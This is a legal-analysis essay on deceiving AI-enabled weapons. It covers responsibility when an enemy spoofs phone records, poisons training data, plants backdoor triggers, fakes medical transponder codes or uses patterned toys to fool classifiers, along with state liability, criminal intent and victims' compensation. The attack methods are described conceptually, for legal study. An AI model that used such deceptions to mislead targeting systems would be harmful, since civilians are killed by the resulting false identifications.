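Suppose Beta alters a villager's call records so that Alpha's targeting system will identify him as a courier and a drone will kill him. This is a civilian false positive, and under the Oslo Manual, Beta would also be responsible because it chose the target. It isn't a parry, because Beta wasn't deflecting an attack. If an analyst noticed the false records and cancelled the strike, Beta might still have carried out an attack, because the commentaries Kwik relies on count failed and intercepted attacks as attacks.

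The analyst does make the case harder if the strike goes ahead, because a person made the final decision to fire. In his Lieber Institute article, Kwik asks, but doesn't answer, whether the operator was reasonable to follow the system's advice and whether the deceiver could foresee that the operator would follow it. These questions matter most when the deceiver didn't want civilians killed. If Beta wanted the villager dead and used false records to bring that about, it should still have an attacker's duties even though its plan depended on deceiving an analyst.

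Kwik assumes that the deceiver wants a military advantage. A neighbour who falsified the same records over a land dispute would fall outside his framework, so ordinary criminal law would be the more obvious place to start.

Now suppose Beta only wants to protect its fighters. It copies their calling patterns onto whichever other phones it can reach, so that Alpha will target those instead. If nobody is carrying or living near the phones, this is a ruse. If ordinary people are using them, Kwik would call it an agnostic false positive, and probably an attack, because Beta can foresee that Alpha may kill them. Boothby could call it a parry if Beta had no particular victims in mind. Under the Oslo Manual, the answer would depend on Beta's intent, and if Beta deliberately chose villagers' phones, it would have chosen a category of target.

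The choice between the approaches matters most in practice when the deceiver may mean no harm, as with a fighter who copies his records onto a stranger's phone. Under Kwik's approach, the fighter would still have to consider what Alpha might do to the stranger.

Finally, suppose Beta scatters errors through the phone records to make Alpha's system less accurate. This is a random drop, and whether anyone's death is foreseeable depends on what "foreseeable" means. Imagine that the errors double the false-positive rate of a system like SKYNET from 0.008% to 0.016%. Among 55 million phones, it would flag another 4,400 innocent ones. If each of those phones' owners had a one in 1,000 chance of dying in a strike, the chance that at least one would die is:

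1 − 0.999^4,400 ≈ 0.988, or about 99%

Beta couldn't name a single victim, but if it knew these figures, it would be almost certain that there would be one.

Kwik gives reasons for both answers. He says that a deceiver who doesn't know what will be hit can still be an attacker, but also that harm can be too abstract to foresee if it depends on the deployer's later decisions. He sets no probability at which harm becomes foreseeable and acknowledges that lawyers have long disagreed about this. Near-certainty that someone will die ought to be enough, because the rules on attacks protect people whose names the attacker doesn't know. But Beta would rarely know the probability.

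### Can anyone prove what the deceiver wanted?

A test that depends on the deceiver's state of mind is only as reliable as the evidence of that state of mind. Kwik quotes Boothby's admission that intent is likely to be hard to establish, and accepts that the evidence may be missing, secret or deliberately disguised. A deceiver can also remove a pattern soon after it has fooled the weapon.

He replies that courts already infer people's intentions from their actions, and that investigators can likewise infer intent from the technical details of a trick. A backdoor gives its maker so much control over what the weapon does, and when, that the maker almost certainly wanted the result. The deployer is probably the only party that can examine its own system, so he urges deployers to keep good records.

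This would work quite well for the turtles. A pattern that makes a toy look like a rifle from almost every angle doesn't appear by accident, and somebody gave the toys to villagers rather than soldiers. It would work less well for phone records. A false record may look the same whether the deceiver wanted to kill the phone's owner or only needed a phone to copy a fighter's pattern onto. The deployer also has a reason to blame its own mistake on an enemy, and it controls most of the evidence.

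Kwik also replies that his framework is mainly for people who want to obey the law and need to know, before they act, which rules apply to them. Beta's planners knew what they were doing when they chose the market, and a clearer definition of attack would not have stopped them. But it could help an officer who wants to protect a column of soldiers and hasn't considered where the enemy's shots will go instead. That officer only needs to be honest about what is likely to happen and doesn't need to prove anything to a court.

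### Poison that acts months later

Poisoned training data might affect a weapon long after the deceiver has lost track of it. Kwik therefore thinks poisoning is generally less likely to count as an attack than showing a pattern to a weapon already in use. The deceiver can't reasonably weigh the civilian harm from a strike that nobody has planned, but may still have failed to take constant care. The deployer also has more time to test the system and find the damage.

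Backdoors begin the same way, but Kwik considers them the most likely of these tricks to count as attacks, because a deceiver who is about to show the weapon the trigger can see who is nearby.

His answer for ordinary poisoning is weaker. He holds the deceiver responsible for foreseeable indiscriminate fire because deployers often can't detect the deception, but skillful poisoning can be just as hard to detect. He also accepts that a very sophisticated deceiver might get past a deployer that took every reasonable step to secure its data. Then the deceiver might not count as an attacker because the harm was too remote, and the deployer might have done nothing wrong. A deceiver could gain a legal advantage by acting early and learning as little as possible about how the weapon will be used.

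Delay alone shouldn't settle the matter. If Beta knows that Alpha will use the poisoned system to guard checkpoints in a crowded city, it can foresee much the same danger whether the guns arrive tomorrow or in six months. Alpha's freedom to put the guns somewhere else, or not to use them, makes the harm harder to foresee.

Boothby raises a harder case in his Lieber Institute article discussing Kwik's project. AI in one state's weapon selects a target, and another state's AI-controlled defences interfere with the weapon so that it attacks civilians instead. Boothby leaves open whether criminal law could sensibly deal with this. Kwik's framework has a similar problem, because the defending software has no purpose or knowledge in the legal sense. Lawyers would have to ask what the people who built or switched on the defences could foresee, which might be very little.

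### Faking protection

A deceiver can also fool a weapon into holding its fire. Hiding is lawful, but Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means making them believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that trust. The classic example is pretending to surrender and then shooting. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, and they dispute how much harm the prohibition covers.

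Samuel White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei give a modern example in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). A convoy of uncrewed vehicles sends out humanitarian transponder codes. The other side's surveillance AI identifies it as a medical convoy, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the label and holds fire. No human ever believes that the vehicles are ambulances. Minutes later, the convoy releases armed drones that kill soldiers.

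In 2024 Kwik favoured the view that this kind of trick isn't perfidy. The treaty refers to an adversary's confidence and belief, and in his view a machine can't be fooled because it only executes its program. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if a human operator cancelled a strike after seeing the false label. He also thought it would be harder to show that deceivers meant to abuse the Red Cross emblem if they didn't know which label the system had given them, as with the soldiers in sunglasses.

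White, Kwik and Velenczei argue, by contrast, that a system relies on a protected signal if the signal makes it hold back an otherwise lawful attack, whether or not anyone believes the signal. In their view, the intention that matters is that of the people who designed or used the deceptive system. They limit their argument to deliberate deception that leads to human harm, and leave open what should happen if software discovers such a trick by itself.

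The newer reading stretches the word "belief", but it fits the rule's purpose better. If only a deceived human counted, an army could lose the rule's protection by letting software recognise ambulances. White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a "compliance paradox", in which a weapon becomes easier to exploit the more faithfully it respects medical signals. Software can also repeat a successful trick across a whole fleet, whereas human perfidy needs people willing to carry it out each time.

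An army that has lost soldiers to a false medical convoy may set its software to give medical signals less weight. The software may then label a convoy carrying patients a threat, even though nobody has falsified anything about it.

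## Does being deceived excuse those who fired, and what is the deceiver guilty of?

Whether Alpha broke the law, and whether anyone on either side committed a crime, depends on separate rules for states and for individuals.

### How a gun's shots become a state's act

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles that hold a state responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. As Zigane explains in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, armed forces are part of the state, so what they do with AI in combat counts as the state's conduct. This is true even if soldiers exceed their authority. The Iranian crew that shot down the Ukrainian airliner PS752 in January 2020 fired without permission, but the shootdown still counts as Iran's conduct.

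A gun that fires by itself is a harder case, because these rules attribute only human conduct to a state. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, treats the commander's decision to use the weapon as that conduct. The drawback she sees is that the state would be responsible only if its commander had acted wrongly, which could be unfair to a commander whose weapon had passed legal review and then malfunctioned in the conditions it was tested for. For future weapons that could rewrite their own operating rules, she suggests treating the weapon itself as an agent of the state, which no one has tried in practice.

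### Is an honest mistake a breach?

The state must also have broken a rule, and lawyers disagree about whether a mistaken attack on civilians breaks the rule of distinction. Pacholska imagines an army base near a front line. Villagers fleeing an armed group approach it after dark, carrying machetes to protect themselves. The base's automatic defences mark them as a threat, and the villagers ignore lights and audio warnings. The commander asks human sentries to check and, after they confirm that the group looks hostile, orders the defences to fire. We assume that nobody could feasibly have checked further.

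Some scholars think that attacking civilians is a breach even if the attacker reasonably took them for fighters. The war crime requires the attacker to act wilfully, but the basic rule against attacking civilians does not mention state of mind. Others reply that "directing" an attack at civilians implies intending to hit civilians, so an attacker who made this mistake has not directed an attack at them.

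Pacholska finds modest support for the second view. The clearest example is New Zealand's military manual, under which a commander's decision isn't unlawful if a place honestly believed to be a military target turns out to be civilian. The United States and Israel have taken similar positions. Court decisions offer less support. In 2005 a claims commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property in Ethiopia, but found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. That finding gives limited support, because shells aimed at a real military target can damage nearby houses without anyone misidentifying the target. In 2017 the English High Court described the rule as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians", but the case concerned arms sales and was not decided on this point.

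Pacholska concludes that it is defensible to treat an honest and reasonable mistake as no breach. On that view, it makes no legal difference whether a computer or a sentry caused the mistake, because the test is whether the commander verified the target. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter whether an enemy caused it. A deployer would have a defence if it had checked properly, and none otherwise.

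In a second version of her story, the base's defences are fully autonomous and fire without human approval. Pacholska considers this a clear breach, since the army had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Alpha's guns are similar to these defences. Alpha could reply that it had done its checking in advance, through tests and the guns' spotless record. That would be a good answer for a warship with seconds to stop a missile, but a poor one for a guard post beside a market, where a soldier could have checked the target on a screen.

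### The airliner over Tehran

The argument over PS752 was about how careful a mistaken attacker must have been. Days after the shootdown, the international lawyer Evelyne Schmid wrote in Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing* (2020) that Iran had most likely violated the law of war but had not committed a war crime. She assumed that the crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, but argued that the mistake was still a violation unless Iran could show what precautions it had taken. Iranian officials had apparently discussed closing the airspace and decided against it, so they knew that airliners might be in danger.

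In December 2020 the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions (2020), Agnès Callamard, sent Iran a letter about what the crew could have noticed. The airliner was climbing steadily at about 500 km/h, while a cruise missile flies low and at about 885 km/h or faster. Its transponder was working. The missile system had a television telescope that might have shown the plane's lights. Other airliners had taken off safely that morning. The crew fired 45 seconds after detecting the plane, and again 30 seconds later. Callamard asked if Iran had investigated whether the soldiers believed they were shooting at a missile and whether that belief was reasonable.

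The misaligned radar, Iran's main explanation, would have had much the same effect as spoofing. If an enemy had shifted the plane's apparent position on purpose, the crew that fired would still have had the plane's speed and height. A deception can make a mistake reasonable only if the deployer's other evidence would not have corrected it.

RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* suggests strict liability, under which a state would be responsible for such a mistake however reasonable it was. Courts have not needed to go that far. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The court thought that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but it still held Russia responsible for violating the passengers' right to life because nobody had taken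 proper steps to identify the target.

### Could spoofing count as force majeure?

A state that has broken a rule can sometimes plead force majeure, which Article 23 of the 2001 articles defines as an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply. According to the Commission's commentary, the defence applies when damage or a storm forces a state's aircraft into another country's airspace. The drone that came down in Estonia in 2025 is a close parallel, because if Russian interference did divert it, Ukraine may have been unable to keep it out of Estonian airspace.

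A deceived classifier fits the definition less well. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, whereas a design flaw that the state overlooked may make the state responsible. Alpha's guns had no broken parts and did what Alpha had set them to do, so their weakness to patterned toys looks more like a design flaw. Sparing the villagers was not impossible either, because Alpha could have switched the guns off on market days.

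The event must also be unforeseen. Both sides in the war in Ukraine routinely spoof satellite navigation, so a state that sends a drone there can hardly claim that it didn't foresee spoofing. An American commander would find that claim especially hard to make, because a Pentagon directive requires AI weapons to withstand spoofing.

Neglecting security would usually defeat any remaining force majeure defence. A state can't rely on that defence if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk, and the commentary also excludes situations caused by a state's neglect, even when the injury was accidental. A deployer might, for example, leave out signal authentication to save money and then lose control of a drone to a false navigation signal. The enemy would have partly caused the loss of control, but the deployer would have made it possible despite knowing how to prevent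 it.

Under the commentary, a state that contributed to the problem unwittingly and in good faith may still use the defence, even if hindsight shows it could have acted differently. The defence should therefore help a deployer most when someone seizes a well-protected weapon by a method nobody had seen before.

### Intent, recklessness and mistake

It is harder to convict an individual than to hold a state responsible. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Under Article 30, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read that phrase to require virtual certainty, so recklessness isn't enough.

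Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element of the crime. An operator who believes that a villager is a rifleman does not intend to attack a civilian. The article doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable, so an operator can be careless enough to make the state responsible and still not be guilty of this crime.

Other courts have applied a lower standard. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessly attacking civilians could count as attacking them wilfully, but that negligence could not. The human rights lawyer Gabor Rona wrote that failing to take enough precautions before firing on PS752 could be a war crime. Schmid replied in Just Security that such a failure does not by itself establish criminal guilt. Even if recklessness were enough, prosecutors would have to prove that the crew knew of a substantial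 risk that the plane was civilian.

The Rome Statute also punishes commanders who failed to act when they should have known that their troops were committing crimes. This rule does not make the commander liable here, because it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and neither a sentry gun nor a deceived operator has.

People who fire by mistake can still be punished for something less than a war crime. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military disciplined sixteen service members but found no war crime, as *Mistakes in War* (2024) recounts. In 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people over the shooting down of Flight PS752 and gave the missile crew's commander the longest sentence.

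### When a commander knows about the weakness

Mistake becomes a weaker excuse as commanders learn more. In *'Mistakes' in War*, a lecture on civilian casualties of American military operations, Hathaway (2024) argued that some errors are predictable and avoidable because they result from a military doing too little to learn from earlier ones. A deceiver whose trick works will probably try it again, so ignoring the first incident is especially dangerous here.

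Suppose Alpha had kept its guns running instead of retiring them. No court has decided such a case, so the answers in this table are only estimates.

| What the commander knows | A crime under the Rome Statute? | A crime where recklessness is enough? | A breach by the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers in general can be fooled | No | Probably not | Only if it neglected feasible protection |
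| Patterned toys have fooled this model in another town | Probably not | Possibly | Probably |
| The guns here have shot people holding these toys, and villagers still have them | Possibly | Probably | Yes |

In the last row, a commander who switches the guns back on before market day is close to certain that they will shoot villagers. The next deaths would be hard to call a mistake of fact, because the commander knows what error the guns will make.

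Small risks that add up are harder to judge. Suppose the guns wrongly fire at one in every 1,000 villagers who pass, and 500 pass each day. The chance of at least one wrongful shooting is about 39% on any given day and above 99.999% over a month. A commander who knows these figures is virtually certain that somebody will be shot. But any army that fights for long enough can be virtually certain of killing some civilians by mistake, and courts do not treat that knowledge alone as an intention to attack them. Unlike an army in general, this commander knows which weapon will make the mistake and could stop using it. That ought to matter a lot, though it may be better evidence of recklessness than of intent.

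The Rome Statute also gives commanders a perverse incentive not to ask for test results. A commander who never asks knows less, and is harder to convict, than one who reads the results and carries on. Ignorance protects the state less, because its duty to do everything feasible includes finding out what the tests showed.

### What crime has the deceiver committed?

Beta's planners wanted the villagers dead but did not fire. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime "through another person", whether or not that other person is guilty. This description fits well if Beta falsifies a villager's phone records and an analyst approves the strike, because Beta has used the analyst's honest mistake to kill.

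Many national legal systems have a similar rule. English law calls a person used in this way an innocent agent. In an 1840 case, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine for the baby. The nurse left it on a shelf, where the nurse's five-year-old child found it and gave some to the baby, who died. The court upheld the mother's conviction for murder, even though the killing had not gone as she planned. Without this doctrine she might have escaped conviction, because an accomplice normally has to help someone who commits a crime, and neither the nurse nor the child had committed one.

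A sentry gun isn't a person, so neither rule applies to it directly. But they are hardly necessary when the instrument is a machine. Someone who kills with a time bomb commits murder personally, and Article 25 also covers committing a crime "as an individual".

It matters more that the gun belonged to Alpha. A bomber sets his own bomb, but here Alpha's commander decided where to put the guns and when to switch them on. In English law, another person's free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the link between the first person's conduct and the death. The commander acted freely but didn't know about the turtles, so the link to Beta should hold. Prosecutors could also argue that the commander was the innocent agent. US federal law avoids much of the difficulty by punishing anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

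For a war crime, prosecutors would also have to show that Beta had directed an attack, which Kwik's framework would accept for the turtles.

A deceiver who only wants the guns to waste ammunition may be merely reckless about stray shots. Because the Rome Statute requires intent, they would then escape criminal liability under it, as a careless commander would. Kwik would still hold the deceiver to an attacker's duties, and the deceiver's state could be responsible for breaching those duties even if nobody was guilty of an international crime.

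The deceiver's state is responsible for its own soldiers. It would be responsible for an armed group or private hackers it used only if it controlled them, and Zigane describes two tests for control. The International Court of Justice requires that the state directed or enforced the violations themselves. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that the state help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions. Zigane prefers this looser test for AI, because explicit orders are extremely difficult to prove when algorithms are opaque and human control is shrinking. The looser test would also suit deception, since a state could pay hackers to disrupt an enemy's drones without ever mentioning civilians.

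### Outside armed conflict

An act is a war crime only if it is connected to an armed conflict. A neighbour who falsifies phone records, or a hacker who fools a police drone in peacetime, would face ordinary charges such as murder, manslaughter or computer crime.

In a similar real case, in December 2017, Tyler Barriss phoned the police in Wichita, Kansas, and claimed he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. He gave the address of a stranger, Andrew Finch. Police surrounded the house, and an officer shot Finch dead when he came to the door. Barriss pleaded guilty to making a false report resulting in death, among other crimes, and received 20 years in prison. The local prosecutor did not charge the officer. Because the false report was itself an offence, federal prosecutors didn't have to prove that Barriss had committed murder through the officer.

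An honest mistake may excuse the person who fired but not the state. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot three members of the Irish Republican Army who they believed were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were carrying no weapons or detonator. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what their superiors told them. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the planners had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. A government that acted on spoofed data could be found in violation for the same reason.

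A mistake also does not excuse someone who had no right to attack the target they imagined. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder over Flight 17. The court accepted that the missile crew might have thought the airliner was a military plane, but ruled that the men had no right to take part in the fighting, so shooting down a military plane would also have been a crime.

### Proving a deception

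Nasu (2025) observes that proving violations during an armed conflict is difficult even in flagrant cases. A claim of deception makes it harder, because the deployer usually holds the logs.

According to the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, a secret military inquiry concluded on the day of the crash that a missile had hit Flight PS752, but Iranian officials publicly denied it for three days. Meanwhile, they reportedly collected the wreckage with bulldozers, which could have destroyed evidence. If Iran had blamed American spoofing instead of a fire, outsiders would have needed the missile unit's own data to test the claim.

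A false claim of spoofing would help an accused soldier more than a state. A state that pleads force majeure has to prove it. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, so a plausible story about spoofing might be enough for an acquittal. International courts can make allowances when a state withholds evidence. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice said that a victim state may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when another state has exclusive control of the place where the harm happened. A court could reason the same way about a deployer that refuses to release its logs.

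Complete logs would settle some cases. If Alpha had kept the guns' video and the exact version of their software, outside experts could run the video again and see whether the software labelled the turtles as rifles. Spoofed data are harder to recognise afterwards. A drone's log may record only a false position, and a phone database may contain a false entry with no trace of who made it. The deployer could also alter its logs, but such changes could be detected if it had sent a neutral body a short code calculated from each day's records. The code wouldn't reveal anything the deployer had left out from the start.

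The deployer also doesn't have to know who deceived it to show that it made an honest mistake. It only needs evidence that the data misled it, whereas a prosecutor has to identify the deceiver to convict them. Investigators did not identify whoever framed the Tor relays, and nobody has publicly proved who faked the warship tracks. After a successful deception, the deployer could easily be excused while the deceiver remains unknown.

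### Where the treaty talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, published in the *Final report* (2019) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW. One is that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)". The principle isn't binding, and a state could consider safeguards and then decide against them, but it makes it harder for any of these governments to claim later that they didn't foresee spoofing.

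The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, has no clause on hacking or spoofing, but some of its general provisions would apply to a deceived weapon. It would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. It would also require states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. Internal investigations would leave the logs with the deployer, so this requirement would do little about false claims of deception. None of the text is final, because the group treats no part as agreed until the whole is agreed.

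The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST reported that the expert group will instead "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide later whether it should be binding. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single state can block them.

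*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from a group that supports a treaty, says that at about two in the morning on the last night of the UN talks, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), although the UN secretary-general had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026.

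## Can the victims' families obtain compensation, and from whom?

A family that loses someone to an honest mistake still has to pay for a funeral and live without that person's wages. Criminal trials are mainly about punishment, and the rules on state responsibility mostly concern what states owe each other, so relatives who want compensation usually have to bring a civil claim or hope for a voluntary payment. The villagers' families could seek compensation from Alpha, from the company that made Alpha's guns, or from Beta.

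### What a wrongful-death claim must show

In American and English law, relatives who sue over a careless killing generally have to prove four things: that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person or company would have, that the breach caused the death, and that the relatives lost something the law compensates, such as the victim's income.

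A family suing the guns' maker might argue that it should have used adversarial training, which teaches software to resist deceptive patterns. They would have to show that this would probably have saved the victim, and published experiments suggest that they could succeed or fail. In Goodfellow and colleagues' test on digits, adversarial training prevented about 80% of the errors, so a court asking what was more likely than not should side with the family. In Madry's test on photographs, it prevented only about 44% of the errors under the stronger attack, so the family could lose even if the maker had been careless not to try it.

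The maker would also blame Beta. Courts have long held that some deliberate acts by other people break the chain of causation, so that whoever was careless earlier isn't liable for what follows. In a Kentucky case from 1910, a railway's tank car derailed and spilled petrol, and a man struck a match. The court said the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

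Some deliberate acts by third parties do not break the chain of causation. In 1948 an English court made a decorator pay for a bracelet stolen from a client's house, which he had left unlocked while he went to fetch wallpaper. He was liable because the risk of theft was exactly what made it careless to leave the door unlocked.

The defendant's liability therefore depends largely on whether the other person's act was the risk the defendant should have guarded against. A railway that spills petrol has more reason to worry about sparks than about arsonists, but a company that builds a weapon for use against an enemy ought to expect the enemy to try to fool it. If the maker was careless because it ignored deception, Beta's deception shouldn't excuse it, though the maker probably wasn't careless if no competent engineer could have foreseen the trick.

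### The families of Iran Air 655

Relatives of people who died when the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air 655 tried to sue the US government for operating the ship negligently and several companies for designing its Aegis combat system badly. They argued that both failures had helped cause the crew to mistake the airliner for a fighter.

The families who sued in *Koohi v. United States* lost without a trial. People can sue the US government only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence, but it excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities "during time of war". Judge Reinhardt (1992), writing for a federal appeals court, held that this exception applied even though neither the United States nor Iran had declared war, because their forces had been fighting on a significant scale.

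Reinhardt gave three reasons why Congress would have wanted the exception. The threat of lawsuits makes people more careful, but Congress didn't want troops to be too cautious in combat. War has countless innocent victims, so it would make little sense to compensate only those harmed by American negligence. And few Americans would want to punish service members for harm they caused while trying to protect their own lives.

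On this reasoning, it does not matter how carefully the crew acted. Reinhardt wrote that the government would have been immune even if the navy had shot down the airliner deliberately, provided it did so to further military aims or to defend lives or property. Proof that someone had deceived the crew would not have helped the families. Another exception in the same law excludes any claim that arises in a foreign country, which also blocks claims by relatives of people killed on foreign soil.

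The companies did not share the government's immunity, but the court dismissed the claims against them too. Reinhardt held that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force, and that holding the companies liable would create such a duty indirectly. He relied partly on three facts: the airliner had left an airport also used by the military, was flying near a combat zone and had failed to communicate its civilian status to the crew. The third is debatable, because the airliner was transmitting a civilian code, though it had not answered the ship's radio warnings. None of these facts would apply to villagers walking home from a market.

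His argument about caution also doesn't apply well to the companies. Engineers who test a combat system months before a battle aren't making decisions under fire, and more caution from them might save soldiers as well as civilians.

The families eventually received money through diplomacy. According to the Islamic Republic of Iran's *Memorial* (1990), Iran started a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. In its own filing, the United States said it had announced its intention to compensate the families immediately. In February 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown, the two governments settled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who had died, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. It did not admit legal liability, and Iran dropped the case.

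That averages about $249,000 per victim. In 2019 Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments to civilians harmed by its operations, which would cover 12 deaths a year at that average. The Iranian passengers' relatives also had a government willing to press their claims for years. Villagers under occupation, or people whose government is fighting alongside the deployer, may not have a government willing to do this.

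### Could the maker of a deceived weapon still be liable?

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected companies from some claims over the design of military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers that only the company knew about. American law on military contractors has since become somewhat more favourable to victims.

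In April 2026 the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) limited how far contractors can rely on this reasoning. A Taliban operative working for one of Fluor's subcontractors built a bomb at Bagram, an American base in Afghanistan, and used it to kill five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who survived with brain injuries, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. The Army had found that Fluor let the bomber borrow tools he didn't need and walk around the base unescorted for nearly an hour, in breach of Army instructions.

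The justices voted six to three to let Hencely's claim continue. They held that being in a war zone does not protect a contractor from a claim over conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. They did not decide whether Fluor was liable. Like a claim over the turtles, the lawsuit accuses a company of failing to prevent somebody else's deliberate attack.

The table gives estimates of how these two rulings would affect a claim that the guns were too easy to deceive, assuming Alpha is the United States.

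| What happened | Would the contractor defence protect the maker? |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon chose the classifier, knowing that patterned objects could fool it | Probably |
| The Pentagon asked for guns that recognise rifles and left the software to the maker | Probably not |
| The contract required resistance to deceptive patterns, and the maker skipped the tests | Probably not |
| The maker knew that patterned toys fooled the guns and hid this from the Pentagon | No |

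If a contract repeats the Pentagon directive's requirement to resist spoofing, a manufacturer that ignores that requirement looks much like Fluor, because it did not do what the government asked.

The villagers' families could still lose because of *Koohi*. Hencely was an American soldier, and he was not suing over force that the US military had directed at him. The justices did not discuss Reinhardt's view that makers owe no duty of care to the targets of such force. His ruling binds only federal courts in the western states, but judges elsewhere could follow it. The outcome may depend on whether a court thinks the claim is about the company's choices in making its software or the army's decision to put armed guns beside a market. The justices still want to protect military decisions like that one.

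If a claim succeeded, the maker might have to pay for much more than its own share of the blame. Justice Samuel Alito noted in his *Hencely* dissent that under South Carolina law Fluor could owe all the compensatory damages, even if the military had also been negligent, because Hencely can't sue the military. A gun maker could similarly end up paying for mistakes by Alpha and a deliberate killing by Beta. This seems hard on the maker, but otherwise the loss would fall on the victims' families, who had no part in any of it. Companies can also pass on some of the cost. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their pricing after the decision.

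### Claims against the deceiver's state

Beta wanted the villagers dead, so it is the most obvious party to sue, but other countries' courts usually can't hear such claims. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had broken international law by letting its courts hear claims against Germany over war crimes from the Second World War. The court held that a state keeps its immunity from foreign courts even when people accuse it of very serious violations. The families would have to sue in Beta's own courts or persuade their government to bring a claim against Beta. Either way, whoever brought the claim would first have to prove that Beta made the turtles.

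### Paying without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, has proposed making states pay whether or not anyone can prove fault. In a 2016 article she argued that states should be responsible for "war torts", meaning serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no person acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she extended the idea to all civilian harm from acts of war, including lawful acts, whatever the weapon.

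The later version would suit cases of deception better because the families would only have to show that Alpha's guns killed their relatives. They wouldn't need the guns' logs or an expert on classifiers, and Alpha couldn't avoid paying by saying that Beta had tricked it. Under the earlier version, Alpha could argue that an honest mistake isn't a violation. The United States paid the Iranian families voluntarily, whereas Crootof would require such payments.

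States have accepted liability without fault in at least one other area. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage it does on the ground, however careful the state was. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. But satellites seldom hit anyone, so accepting that treaty cost governments little, whereas a state at war could face thousands of claims.

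A wealthy state might also come to treat the payments as an ordinary cost of fighting. Crootof argues that having to pay would give states a reason to prevent harm, which is plausible if the sums are large enough.

A further problem is that Beta could use false signals to make Alpha's guns kill villagers, leaving Alpha to pay compensation. Alpha could pay the families promptly and then seek the money from Beta. If nobody could prove the deception, Alpha would bear the loss. That seems fairer than leaving the families uncompensated, since Alpha chose to use the guns and holds the evidence about why they fired.

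### The killing of Andrew Finch

Andrew Finch's death in Wichita in 2017 followed a swatting call by Tyler Barriss, a false emergency report meant to send armed police to another person's home. The case shows what can happen when courts can deal with both the caller and the police he deceived.

Nobody had meant to target Finch. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, in *California Man Sentenced In Deadly Wichita Swatting Case*, two gamers, Casey Viner and Shane Gaskill, fell out while playing Call of Duty. Viner asked Barriss, the hoaxer, to swat Gaskill. Gaskill found out, dared Barriss to do it and gave him his former address. Barriss was therefore acting on false data himself. Like someone who feeds false data to a weapon, he could set off an armed response but not control whom it hit.

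Police surrounded the house after dark, expecting a killer with hostages. When Finch opened the door, officers in different places shouted different commands. About ten seconds later Justin Rapp, an officer some 40 yards away, shot him in the chest. Finch was unarmed. Rapp said he had seen Finch move as if drawing a gun.

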